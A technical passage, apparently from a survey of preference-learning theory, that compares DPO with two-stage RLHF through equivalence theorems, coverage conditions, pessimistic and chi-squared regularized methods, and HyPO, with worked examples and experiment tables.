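The methods are guaranteed to agree only if the reference gives every response a positive probability. If the invented case also included a response D that the reference never produces, no comparison drawn from the reference would include D, and the DPO loss would depend only on the ratios among the policy's probabilities for A, B and C. A policy that answers D 90% of the time would therefore minimize the loss as long as it divided the other 10% among A, B and C in the correct ratios. This policy can't be optimal for two-stage RLHF, because its KL penalty is infinite.

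Language models formally satisfy the premise because the softmax function at their output gives every token some probability, but that probability can be extremely small. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and β is 0.05, the value that Swamy and colleagues use in their DPO runs. Two-stage RLHF can give this response half the total probability only if the response's fitted reward exceeds that of ordinary responses by about 11.5. A reward model whose scores always stay between −5 and 5 cannot produce that difference, whereas DPO has no such limit unless the policy class imposes one. The classes then no longer match, even though every probability is positive.

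### The data-processing argument

Swamy and colleagues also give a more general reason to doubt that sampling helps, based on the data-processing inequality of information theory. If one computes something from data, the result cannot contain more information about the source of the data than the data did. In two-stage RLHF the chain is

$$r^* \;\to\; \text{comparisons} \;\to\; \hat r \;\to\; \text{scored samples} \;\to\; \hat\pi.$$

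The argument assumes that the comparisons are the only new evidence about r\* that training receives. The starting model may have learned a good deal about what people like during pretraining, but both methods start from the same model, so this favors neither. The developer computes the reward model r̂ from the comparisons and the starting model, so r̂ cannot add preference information to them. Sampling from the current policy adds none either, because that policy is derived from the same sources and generating text brings in nothing from outside. The scores on the samples come from r̂. The final policy therefore contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons and the starting model, and DPO has both.

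If people label the new responses, or if the reward model was trained on other comparisons, the first premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Even the reinforcement-learning stage does not strictly require sampling. Given r̂, one could in principle compute the optimal policy by soft value iteration, which starts from every finished response and works backwards to the value of each partial one. This calculation is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ responses of 53 tokens, the length limit in Swamy and colleagues' summarization task. But the optimal policy is still fully determined before any responses are sampled from the policy.

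Swamy and colleagues prove that sampling from the policy has no effect on the average update in a variant of SPIN, a method that treats human-written answers as winners and the policy's own samples as losers. The variant replaces the logistic function in the loss with a straight line, and its average update equals that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. Lowering the probability of the policy's samples in proportion to how often it writes them has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. This cancellation does not carry over to DPO, because its logistic loss weights pairs unequally.

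The inequality is correct, but it does not rank the two methods, because DPO's policy is also computed from the comparisons and the same limit applies to it. Which method does better depends on how well each uses the information. For example, the average of ten measurements contains less information than the ten measurements, but it is usually a better estimate than the first measurement alone. The inequality leaves at least three things open.

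One is that redundant examples can reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as extra filled-in cells can make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. Swamy and colleagues raise this possibility, but their test of it found little benefit.

Another is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning algorithm to learn some functions rather than others that fit the labels equally well. A network may need fewer labels to learn a simple reward than to learn the complicated policy that corresponds to it. Swamy and colleagues favor this explanation for the advantage of online training in their experiments.

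The third is regularization. The weights of the policy and the reference model determine the reverse KL, so samples strictly add no information about it. In practice, however, estimating it requires samples from the policy, which only the online method has.

### The same set, but which member?

The 2025 version of the proof assumes a unique optimum "for simplicity". The later version allows multiple optima, which is the relevant case for language models, and proves that both methods have the same set of optima. Any policy one method could return is therefore a possible result of the other, but two actual training runs may still return different policies.

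The invented case shows how they can differ. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons, all between A and B, and gradient descent adjusts a separate score for each response. DPO starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero. Training raises B's score by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The resulting policy produces A 38% of the time, B 52% and C 10%.

A reward model usually gets a new output layer, so its initial scores are arbitrary. Suppose it initially scores A and B at 0 and C at 2. Training on the labels changes the scores of A and B exactly as before and leaves C at 2. Reinforcement learning then produces 23% A, 31% B and 46% C. Both policies make B 1.36 times as likely as A, fit the labels perfectly, and belong to the set the theorem describes.

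Their regularized values at β = 1 are 0.61 for DPO and 0.74 for two-stage RLHF. If C had started at −2, RLHF would have scored only 0.42 with the same labels. The theorem holds no matter how few responses the comparisons cover, but poorer coverage makes the shared set larger, so the outcome depends more on where training starts and which path it takes.

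## Coverage: which responses the data must contain

If the data compare only A with B, neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss determines how much probability C should get. Coverage conditions limit how much the data can leave out if a method's guarantee is to hold. Two papers from 2024 use coverage to argue that DPO needs more complete data than two-stage RLHF. This seems to contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem that the two methods have the same optima whatever the comparisons cover.

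### Three conditions

Let μ be the distribution that produced the compared responses. It covers a policy π with constant C if π(y|x) ≤ C·μ(y|x) for every prompt and response. With C = 10, for example, no response is more than ten times as likely under the policy as in the data. Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the data, so μ = π_ref, and discuss three versions of the condition:

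$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{global:}\quad & \max_{x,y}\ \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \ \text{ for every policy } \pi,\\
\text{local:}\quad & \max_{x,y}\ \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\le C_{k} \ \text{ for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le k,\\
\text{single-policy:}\quad & \max_{x,y}\ \pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\le C_{*}.
\end{aligned}
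$$

Global coverage is the strongest coverage condition. It must hold for every policy, including one that always writes the reference's rarest response, so C_glo is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference. There are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻²⁴⁹, and C_glo is at least 10²⁴⁹. A language model therefore satisfies global coverage in principle, but C_glo is too large for the condition to be useful in practice.

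Local coverage applies only to policies in a "KL ball" of radius k around the reference, so C_k is never larger than C_glo. Single-policy coverage applies only to the optimal policy π\*, so local coverage implies it if π\* lies in the ball. Single-policy coverage is easy to satisfy when the reference generated the data. If true rewards lie between −R and R, the formula for π\* implies that no response is more than e^(2R/β) times as likely under π\* as under the reference. With R = 1, this bound is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

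These ratios don't account for similarities between responses. Kim and colleagues instead measure coverage on features, for the log-linear policies described earlier, which are proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(θ·ψ(y)). One policy covers a second with constant C if, in every direction of feature space, the features vary at most C times as much under the second policy as under the first. For example, if the reward is a linear function of length alone, comparisons of short responses with medium ones determine the reward of long ones, even if the data contain no long responses. The feature constant never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller. Kim and colleagues also track how it improves during training.

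### A policy that only DPO can return

The earlier of the two arguments is a small counterexample. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy two-stage RLHF can return also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot return some of the policies that minimize this loss. The proof of the first claim uses the same reasoning as the equivalence theorems.

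The second half uses three responses and a single comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A DPO solution | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| The RLHF solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The DPO loss here is log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β). It is zero when the policy gives y₂ zero probability, regardless of how it splits the rest between y₁ and y₃. RLHF never produces y₃, because y₃ has zero probability under the reference policy.

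The example depends on two special features: the unanimous label and the reference probability of exactly zero for y₃. Only an infinite reward difference can fit a unanimous label, so even the RLHF row is a limit that no finite reward reaches.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. DPO raised the probability of some responses that the data did not cover, in one case from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The strict half of the theorem cannot explain this difference, because the starting probability of 11% is not zero. More likely, the two training runs reached different solutions from a shared set.

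### The separation with bounded rewards

Song and colleagues remove the unanimous label. They assume that true rewards lie between −R and R, which makes every preference somewhat noisy, and they assume that both methods have learned well from the data. Learning well means that the fitted reward r̂, explicit or implicit, has a small squared error on the reference's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

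This condition assumes that DPO learns more than comparisons can provide, because they can determine rewards only up to a shift. Even so, Proposition 4.1 shows that if global coverage fails, some policy meets the condition and has a regularized value of minus infinity.

The construction again has a response y₃ that the reference never produces. It starts from the optimal policy, which divides its probability between y₁ and y₂, and multiplies both probabilities by e^(−√ε/β). This lowers both implicit rewards by √ε, so the squared error is exactly ε. The probability removed from y₁ and y₂ goes to y₃, which receives 9.5% when ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1. Since y₃ has zero probability under the reference, the reverse KL is infinite. A similar construction works for IPO.

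The value would be minus infinity even if y₃ were an excellent response with a probability of one in a billion. The proposition therefore shows that DPO can incur an unlimited KL penalty, but people would not necessarily dislike its responses.

If global coverage holds, the policy can't do this, and Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues bounds DPO's loss. Theorem 4.2 gives a bound of the same form for two-stage RLHF, but with the local constant:

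$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{k}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\ \text{ with } k=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Both proofs begin by bounding the loss in regularized value by an error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from the trained policy. The learning condition limits this error only on responses from the reference policy. Each of the other two policies can make a response up to C times as likely as the reference does, so the squared error on their pairs of responses can be up to C² times larger, which becomes a factor of C after taking the square root.

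The two bounds differ because RLHF's policy has to lie in a KL ball. The quantity R' is a limit on the fitted reward, which Assumption 4.4 requires to lie between −R' and R'. Lemma 4.1 then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, so the optimal policy for r̂ can differ from it only if the gain in fitted reward is at least β times the KL. All scores lie between −R' and R', so the gain can't exceed 2R' and the KL can't exceed 2R'/β.

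DPO has no corresponding assumption. Song and colleagues defend this difference by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize an explicit reward model's scores. They see no natural class of policies that would similarly limit the implicit reward, β log π/π_ref. They concede that without Assumption 4.4 their counterexample would also work against RLHF, because training would move all the probability to y₃ if the reward model gave it an unlimited score.

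*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO, which may learn the wrong ranking when its policy class cannot represent the true reward and some pairs are much more common than others. This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. That assumption can fail even with unlimited data if the policy class is misspecified.

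### When every response is possible

A language model's softmax output gives every response a positive probability. If there are finitely many responses, a finite C_glo therefore always exists, so the premise of Proposition 4.1 never holds exactly. The strict half of the theorem by Xu and colleagues doesn't apply either.

If rewards are also unrestricted, the two methods have the same set of solutions, because rewards and policies match one-to-one, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. Any DPO solution that favors y₃ therefore corresponds to a reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, and RLHF with that reward function returns the same policy. Swamy and colleagues' theorem applies to this case, so it does not need a coverage condition.

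Methods can share the same solutions even when those solutions are bad. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes the DPO solutions for a finite dataset whose labels a model can fit perfectly, with a reference policy that gives every response positive probability. A policy minimizes the loss if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response some probability. It can put almost all the remaining probability on responses that appear in no comparison.

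Xiong and colleagues' requirement for DPO is much the same as Song and colleagues' requirement of global coverage, although it looks like the weaker condition of single-policy coverage. Xiong and colleagues require the ratio of π\*(y) to μ(y) to be finite for every response y, where μ is the distribution the data come from, even if the amount of data is unlimited. Because π\* gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce, a finite ratio means that the data must include all of those responses. Xiong and colleagues also consider only policies that never produce anything outside that set, which rules out the counterexample in Proposition 4.1.

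### A bounded reward and a rare response

The following calculation, which does not come from any paper, replaces the zero with a small probability. The reference gives y₁ and y₂ 49.95% each and y₃ 0.1%. The dataset contains unlimited comparisons of y₁ with y₂ and none involving y₃, and the true reward of y₁ is 1 higher than that of y₂. A dataset of only 500 pairs drawn from this reference would also contain no y₃ 37% of the time.

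DPO makes y₁ more likely than y₂ by a factor of e^(1/β) and leaves y₃ free to have any probability below 100%. A reward model must also learn the difference of 1, but suppose that its scores have to stay between −1 and 1. The most favorable scores for y₃ are then 0 for y₁, −1 for y₂ and 1 for y₃. The resulting policy gives y₃

$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}+0.4995\,(1+e^{-1/\beta})}.$$

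This is the highest probability that any permitted reward model can produce. Suppose the true rewards of the three responses are 1, 0 and −1, so that y₃ is a bad response. The table gives the largest possible loss in regularized value compared with the optimal policy.

| β | Highest probability of y₃ with bounded rewards | Largest loss with bounded rewards | Largest loss with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
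| 1 | 0.4% | 0.008 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.03 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2.55 | 2.62 |

The data contain no information about y₃, but the bound on rewards still protects RLHF almost completely at β = 1 and hardly at all at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates y₃ can produce a policy with a regularized value of −1.62, compared with 0.50 for the untrained reference.

The protection depends on R'/β, the size of the permitted rewards relative to the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, but we cannot tell from β alone which row applies to a real system. A reward model with scores between −5 and 5 at β = 0.5 has the same ratio as the last row.

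The table gives worst cases, as the theorems do. If DPO starts at the reference and gradient descent adjusts a separate score for each response, as in the previous section's example, only the scores of y₁ and y₂ change. This gives y₃ a probability of about 0.09% at β = 1 and 0.001% at β = 0.1, so DPO does no harm here, even though its loss permits a disastrous policy. In a real network, the responses share parameters, so training on y₁ and y₂ can also change y₃'s score.

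### How much weaker is local coverage?

In the same example, C_glo is 1,000. At β = 0.1 and R' = 1, Lemma 4.1 limits RLHF's KL divergence to 20, but no policy can have a KL divergence above log 1,000, or about 6.9, from this reference. The KL ball of radius 20 therefore contains every policy, so C_k equals C_glo and Song and colleagues' theorems give the two methods the same guarantee.

At β = 1 the KL limit is 2, which excludes some policies. But the KL ball still contains a policy that gives y₃ a probability of 39%, so C_k is 386. The bounded reward model could not raise that probability above 0.4%. The proof loses most of the protection when it replaces the bound on rewards with the KL bound that follows from it.

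The gain from local coverage can be even smaller for realistic response lengths. Suppose the rarest response has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ and the policy class is unrestricted. A policy with a KL of 2 can give that response a probability of 0.35%, so C_k is only about 280 times smaller than C_glo and still exceeds 10²⁴⁶. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL can permit exponentially large probability ratios, so they separately assume that C_k is reasonably small. This assumption seems very strong unless the policy class excludes most such policies.

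A more direct argument avoids the KL ball. If fitted rewards lie between −R' and R', the formula for the optimal policy implies that no response can become more than e^(2R'/β) times as likely as under the reference. The same holds for π\* with R in place of R'. Using these ratios in the proof of Theorem 4.2 gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\le\sqrt{2}\;e^{(R+R')/\beta}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

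with no coverage assumption beyond data drawn from the reference. At β = 1 and R = R' = 1 the exponential factor is 7.4, so the guarantee is useful. At β = 0.1 it is 485 million, and ε would have to be extraordinarily small.

Single-policy coverage cannot replace these constants. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is too weak for a meaningful guarantee on two-stage RLHF, and the example at β = 0.1 supports this conjecture. The optimal policy nearly always answers y₁, so C\* is only about 2. Suppose we use the reward model that gives y₃ its highest score. After the best shift, its scores are exactly right for y₁ and y₂ and too high by 3 for y₃, and its average squared error ε on the reference's responses is only 0.009. C\*√ε is then 0.19, but the policy trained on this reward model loses 2.55. If the reference probability of y₃ shrinks, and β shrinks with it so that the trained policy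 still answers y₃ 98% of the time, C\*√ε goes to zero while the loss stays above 2. Therefore, no bound of this form can hold with the same constant for all β.

### What the theorem separates

A DPO policy could in principle obey the same limit. Song and colleagues consider an idealized version of DPO that first discards every policy whose KL from the reference exceeds 2R'/β. They prove that this version has the same guarantee as RLHF, although it uses the same comparisons as ordinary DPO and no explicit reward model. The filter cannot be run on a real policy class, so their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a reverse KL penalty instead.

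The log-linear policies that Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues study obey such a limit automatically. If the parameter vector θ has length at most B and feature vectors have length at most 1, then log(π/π_ref) differs by at most 2B between any two responses, so the implicit reward is bounded up to a shift. In this class, DPO and two-stage RLHF have identical losses, and the separation disappears. Song and colleagues' claim that no natural policy class bounds the implicit reward is reasonable for neural networks but false for the log-linear policies that much of the theory uses.

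Under the coverage result, a method thus benefits from bounded rewards and from a KL penalty that acts on the policy's own responses, not only through responses in the data. Two-stage RLHF usually has both, while standard DPO has neither. But the distinction is not between offline and online methods, because offline methods that add pessimism, by penalizing responses about which the data provide little information, need less coverage than Song and colleagues require for RLHF. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites a result that such a method can compete with any policy the dataset covers well. Xiong and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a pessimistic method whose shortfall against a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy.

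### Why exploration is the wrong explanation

A common account of the separation is that RLHF can find good responses that are missing from the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, gives this as the proof idea for Song and colleagues' result. In its sketch, an offline method is limited to its dataset, whereas an online method generates new responses during training and so can find high-reward ones that the dataset lacks.

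RLHF generates new responses, but it scores them with a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, so its score for an uncovered response is an extrapolation. The proof's guarantee comes from limiting how much these scores can change the policy, not from exploration. In the zero-probability example, RLHF does better because it never generates y₃.

Raheja and Pochhi also define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone. Song and colleagues conjecture that this single-policy condition is not enough for RLHF, and their theorem instead assumes that the reference policy covers every policy in a KL ball.

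The example with a rare y₃ shows why sampling without new labels can't reveal whether a response is good. Suppose the true reward of y₃ is either 1, as good as y₁, or −1, the worst of the three. Comparisons of y₁ with y₂ are the same in both cases, so they lead to the same reward model, and reinforcement learning then produces the same policy no matter how often it samples y₃. New labels comparing y₃ with y₁ would distinguish the cases, since y₃ would win 50% of the time in the first and 12% in the second.

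## Regularization: what keeps the policy near its reference

Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO can fail unless the reference policy covers every response. Proofs for other offline methods require the comparisons to cover only one good policy, which is a much weaker condition. Both results assume a fixed set of comparisons, so they seem to contradict each other.

The results are compatible because the negative result applies only to particular losses. The DPO loss does not constrain the probability of an unseen response, but another method could use the same comparisons and keep that response rare because they contain no information about it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider overoptimization more generally, where true quality falls while the fitted reward keeps rising. They ask whether this happens because the data lack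 the necessary information or because the algorithm uses them badly, and argue that the algorithm is often at fault.

The positive results also give a different guarantee. The trained policy's average true reward, with no KL penalty subtracted, is nearly as high as that of any policy the data cover well. If the data don't cover the best response, these methods will miss it.

### A small KL can hide a huge ratio

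Suppose the reference writes some response once in a trillion times, and training raises this to 1% while shrinking all other probabilities in proportion. The response is now ten billion times as likely, but the reverse KL is only 0.22. The KL is small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's responses. For this response the logarithm is 23, and the policy writes it only 1% of the time. Song and colleagues note that, in general, if a policy has a KL of k and assigns probability p to a response, the ratio for that response can be as large as about e^(k/p).

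Errors in the fitted reward depend on the average of the ratio itself:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If the fitted reward has mean squared error ε on the reference's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most √(C^π ε), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, C^π is about 100 million. If the fitted reward is wrong by 1 on the rare response and correct elsewhere, ε is 10⁻¹² and the bound is 0.01, which equals the actual average error on the policy's responses. The average error is ten billion times larger under the policy than under the reference, even though the KL is only 0.22.

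### Planning for the worst reward

The most direct remedy is explicit pessimism. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a set margin of the best fit. Call this set R(D). Their method then chooses the policy with the best worst-case lead over a baseline distribution μ:

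$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in R(D)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(y)]\Big).$$

The method subtracts a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. A natural choice for μ is the distribution of responses in the data.

In the example at the end of the previous section, both possibilities stay in R(D) because the comparisons could not show whether y₃ was as good as y₁ or the worst response. The policy has to do well even if y₃ is the worst response, so it always answers y₁.

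The guarantee depends on a coverage number K for the target policy. Each reward function in the class has an average error on the difference in reward between a target response and a baseline response, and a root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. K is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over the class. With n comparisons, the trained policy's shortfall against the target is of order K/√n, up to factors for the size of the reward class and the range of rewards. If the target is the baseline itself, K is zero, so with high probability the trained policy is at least as good as the baseline.

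K² is at most C, the largest probability ratio between the target and the data, if the baseline is one of the data distributions. Zhan and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can reduce the shortfall below order √((C−1)/n) once n is large. Pessimism removes the need to cover bad policies, but the data must still cover the target's complete responses, which is difficult when they are long. If the target makes each of 50 tokens 1.2 times as likely as in the data, the whole response becomes about 9,100 times as likely. Covering individual tokens is not enough, because each label applies to a complete response. Zhan and colleagues construct problems where coverage is good at every step but the shortfall stays constant however many comparisons there are.

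They acknowledge that the worst-case step is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same problem in a related method, which subtracts the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions.

### A supervised loss as the adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a version that a developer can run. Here an adversary picks the reward function that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus η times the policy's regularized lead over the baseline, and the policy maximizes the result. If one can swap the order of the two steps, the policy's best reply to each reward function r is the usual optimum π_r, whose regularized value is β log Z. For a baseline response y₀, the lead is then

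$$\beta\log Z-r(y_0)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0)}.$$

Putting this back and dropping a constant leaves a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu}\big[-\log\pi(y_0)\big].$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which Liu and colleagues apply to the winning responses in their experiments. It resolves the one-comparison example of Xu and colleagues because it is lowest when the winner y₁ gets all the probability.

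The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards form a convex class, but the rewards a neural network can represent need not, and Huang and colleagues show what can happen without convexity.

Suppose there are n comparisons. The reference gives a safe response probability 1/2, two rare responses 1/(2n) each, and a worthless response the rest. The safe response has reward 1/2. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the reward class contains only the two ways of assigning them. About 14% of datasets include neither rare response, so the method has to guess which one is good. If the guess is wrong, a small β moves much of the probability to the bad rare response. A large β avoids this but keeps the policy too close to the reference. In a two-prompt version of this problem, Huang and colleagues prove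 that, whatever the weight on the supervised term, DPO with that term falls short of the safe response by a constant amount if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by an amount of order 1/log n if β is larger.

If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, the adversary could choose it. Both rare responses would then score 1/2, the same as the safe one, so a policy would gain nothing by shifting probability to either.

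### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds the chi-squared divergence to the reverse KL penalty. Its objective is the average reward minus β times the sum of the two divergences. The chi-squared divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2, so the penalty grows with C^π, which also amplifies reward errors.

The derivation follows DPO's. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the penalty is the average of a convex function f(z) over the reference's responses, the best policy normally satisfies

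$$r^*(x,y)=\beta f'(z)+\text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

For KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads to DPO. For chi-squared, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and f′(z) = z − 1. This derivative is finite at zero, so the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation fails for them. Including the KL term prevents this. The sum of the two derivatives is φ(z) = z + log z, and the new loss puts φ where DPO has a logarithm:

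$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big).$$

The clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, for true rewards between 0 and R.

For large ratios, φ(z) grows like z instead of log z. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,026 and 11.

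The following calculation, which is not from any paper, applies both penalties to the rare-response example from the previous section. The reference again gives y₃ a probability of 0.1%, the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the reward model overrates y₃ by 3.

| β | y₃ under KL | Average true reward under KL | y₃ under the mixed penalty | Average true reward under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
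| 1 | 0.4% | 0.72 | 0.2% | 0.62 |
| 0.37 | 2.7% | 0.88 | 0.4% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −0.96 | 1.0% | 0.98 |

The mixed penalty is stricter at the same β, so comparing the best entry for each penalty is fairer. KL reaches at most 0.88 at any β, because a larger β leaves too much probability on y₂ and a smaller β moves it to y₃. The mixed penalty reaches 0.98 because β can be small without moving probability to y₃.

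This is how the penalty acts as pessimism. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on the reference's responses, and let q = √C^π. Leaving out constants, the fitted reward can overstate a policy's value by at most sq, and the penalty removes βq². The difference, sq − βq², is never more than s²/(4β), however far the policy moves. KL can't guarantee this, because it may stay small while q becomes enormous. The penalty also counts against the target policy π′, at a cost of about βC^π′. With β chosen to balance the two, Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

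$$\text{shortfall}\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The best β depends on the target's coverage, which the developer usually doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all targets at once, but replaces √C^π′ with C^π′.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels on pairs from the reference, and a policy class that contains the optimum for the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class has implicit rewards, now βφ(z), that differ by more than V between two responses to the same prompt. The guarantee depends heavily on this last assumption. If y₃ is in no comparison and the policy class is unrestricted, the χPO loss constrains its probability no more than the DPO loss does, and the clipping doesn't help because it applies only to pairs in the data. But with β = 1, a policy that wrote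 y₃ 90% of the time would need an implicit reward for y₃ more than 900 above the others, so any sensible V excludes it. Under DPO's logarithm, the same gap is less than 10. Song and colleagues' theorem for two-stage RLHF also relied on a bound on rewards, but such a bound provides more protection under χPO.

On the problem with two rare responses, χPO's shortfall against the safe response is of order 1/√n after n comparisons. Ignoring constants, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons at that rate, but e^100 at a rate of 1/log n.

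Huang and colleagues also tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR task), with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. At a standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. χPO's win rate therefore fell much less than DPO's at the worse settings, but a developer who had already tuned DPO would have gained little by switching to χPO in this experiment.

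The guarantee requires Bradley–Terry or a similar assumption about preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which may contain cycles, coverage of a single policy is not enough for any offline method, even with only two candidate preference models.

### Rates for reward and for regularized value

The three guarantees so far all measure average true reward, and all shrink as 1/√n. Their other conditions differ.

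| Method | Main assumptions about the model classes | Shortfall, ignoring constants | Practical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Bounded reward class that contains r\* | K/√n | None that is exact |
| Liu and colleagues | The same, plus a convex-like class for the practical loss | K²/√n | DPO plus supervised loss |
| Huang and colleagues | Policy class contains the mixed-penalty optimum and has bounded implicit rewards | √(C^π′/n) with tuned β | DPO with φ in place of log |

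*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the supervised-loss approach to data with some corrupted labels and adds a length penalty. It proves rates that match the best known ones for clean data without a length penalty.

For the regularized value at a fixed β, a faster rate is possible. The argument is short and is this reference's own. Let d(y) be the error of the fitted reward on response y. The trained policy's loss in regularized value is β KL(π‖π\*). If the errors are small compared with β, this is approximately

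$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}[d(y)]}{2\beta}.$$

With A, B and C at β = 1, overrating C by 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.0011, and overrating it by 0.01 causes about a hundredth of that loss. Squared reward errors typically shrink as 1/n, so the loss does too. The variance is over the optimal policy's responses, which suggests that covering this one policy would be enough.

Covering the optimal policy is enough only while the errors are small. In the rare-response example at β = 0.1, the error on y₃ is thirty times β, and this coverage does not prevent the failure. A general theorem therefore has to rule out large errors first, either by assuming broader coverage or by using pessimism.

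The 1/(βn) and 1/√n rates don't conflict. Liu and colleagues use the KL penalty only as part of their method and don't count it in the result, so they set β to 1/√n, which turns a loss of order 1/(βn) into one of order 1/√n.

### HyPO: measuring the KL on the policy's own responses

Song and colleagues propose a less drastic method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which adds λ times the reverse KL to the DPO loss. Each training step combines a batch of stored comparisons with unlabelled samples from the current policy, and uses the samples' log ratios to estimate the KL's gradient. HyPO needs no reward model or critic, but it must generate text throughout training.

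The rare-response example shows how adding a KL penalty to DPO can help, even though KL is too weak to provide pessimism. DPO's loss doesn't constrain the probability of y₃, so even a tiny λ selects the solution with the smallest KL. At β = 0.1, that policy produces y₃ 0.2% of the time. Two-stage RLHF reached 98% at the same β because its reward model favored y₃ and the KL penalty was too weak to offset this. The weak penalty is enough for DPO in this example because nothing in the loss raises the probability of y₃. In a real network, training on some responses can raise the probability of others, so HyPO's penalty could also have to offset an increase in y₃.

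The main experiments used the TL;DR task, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

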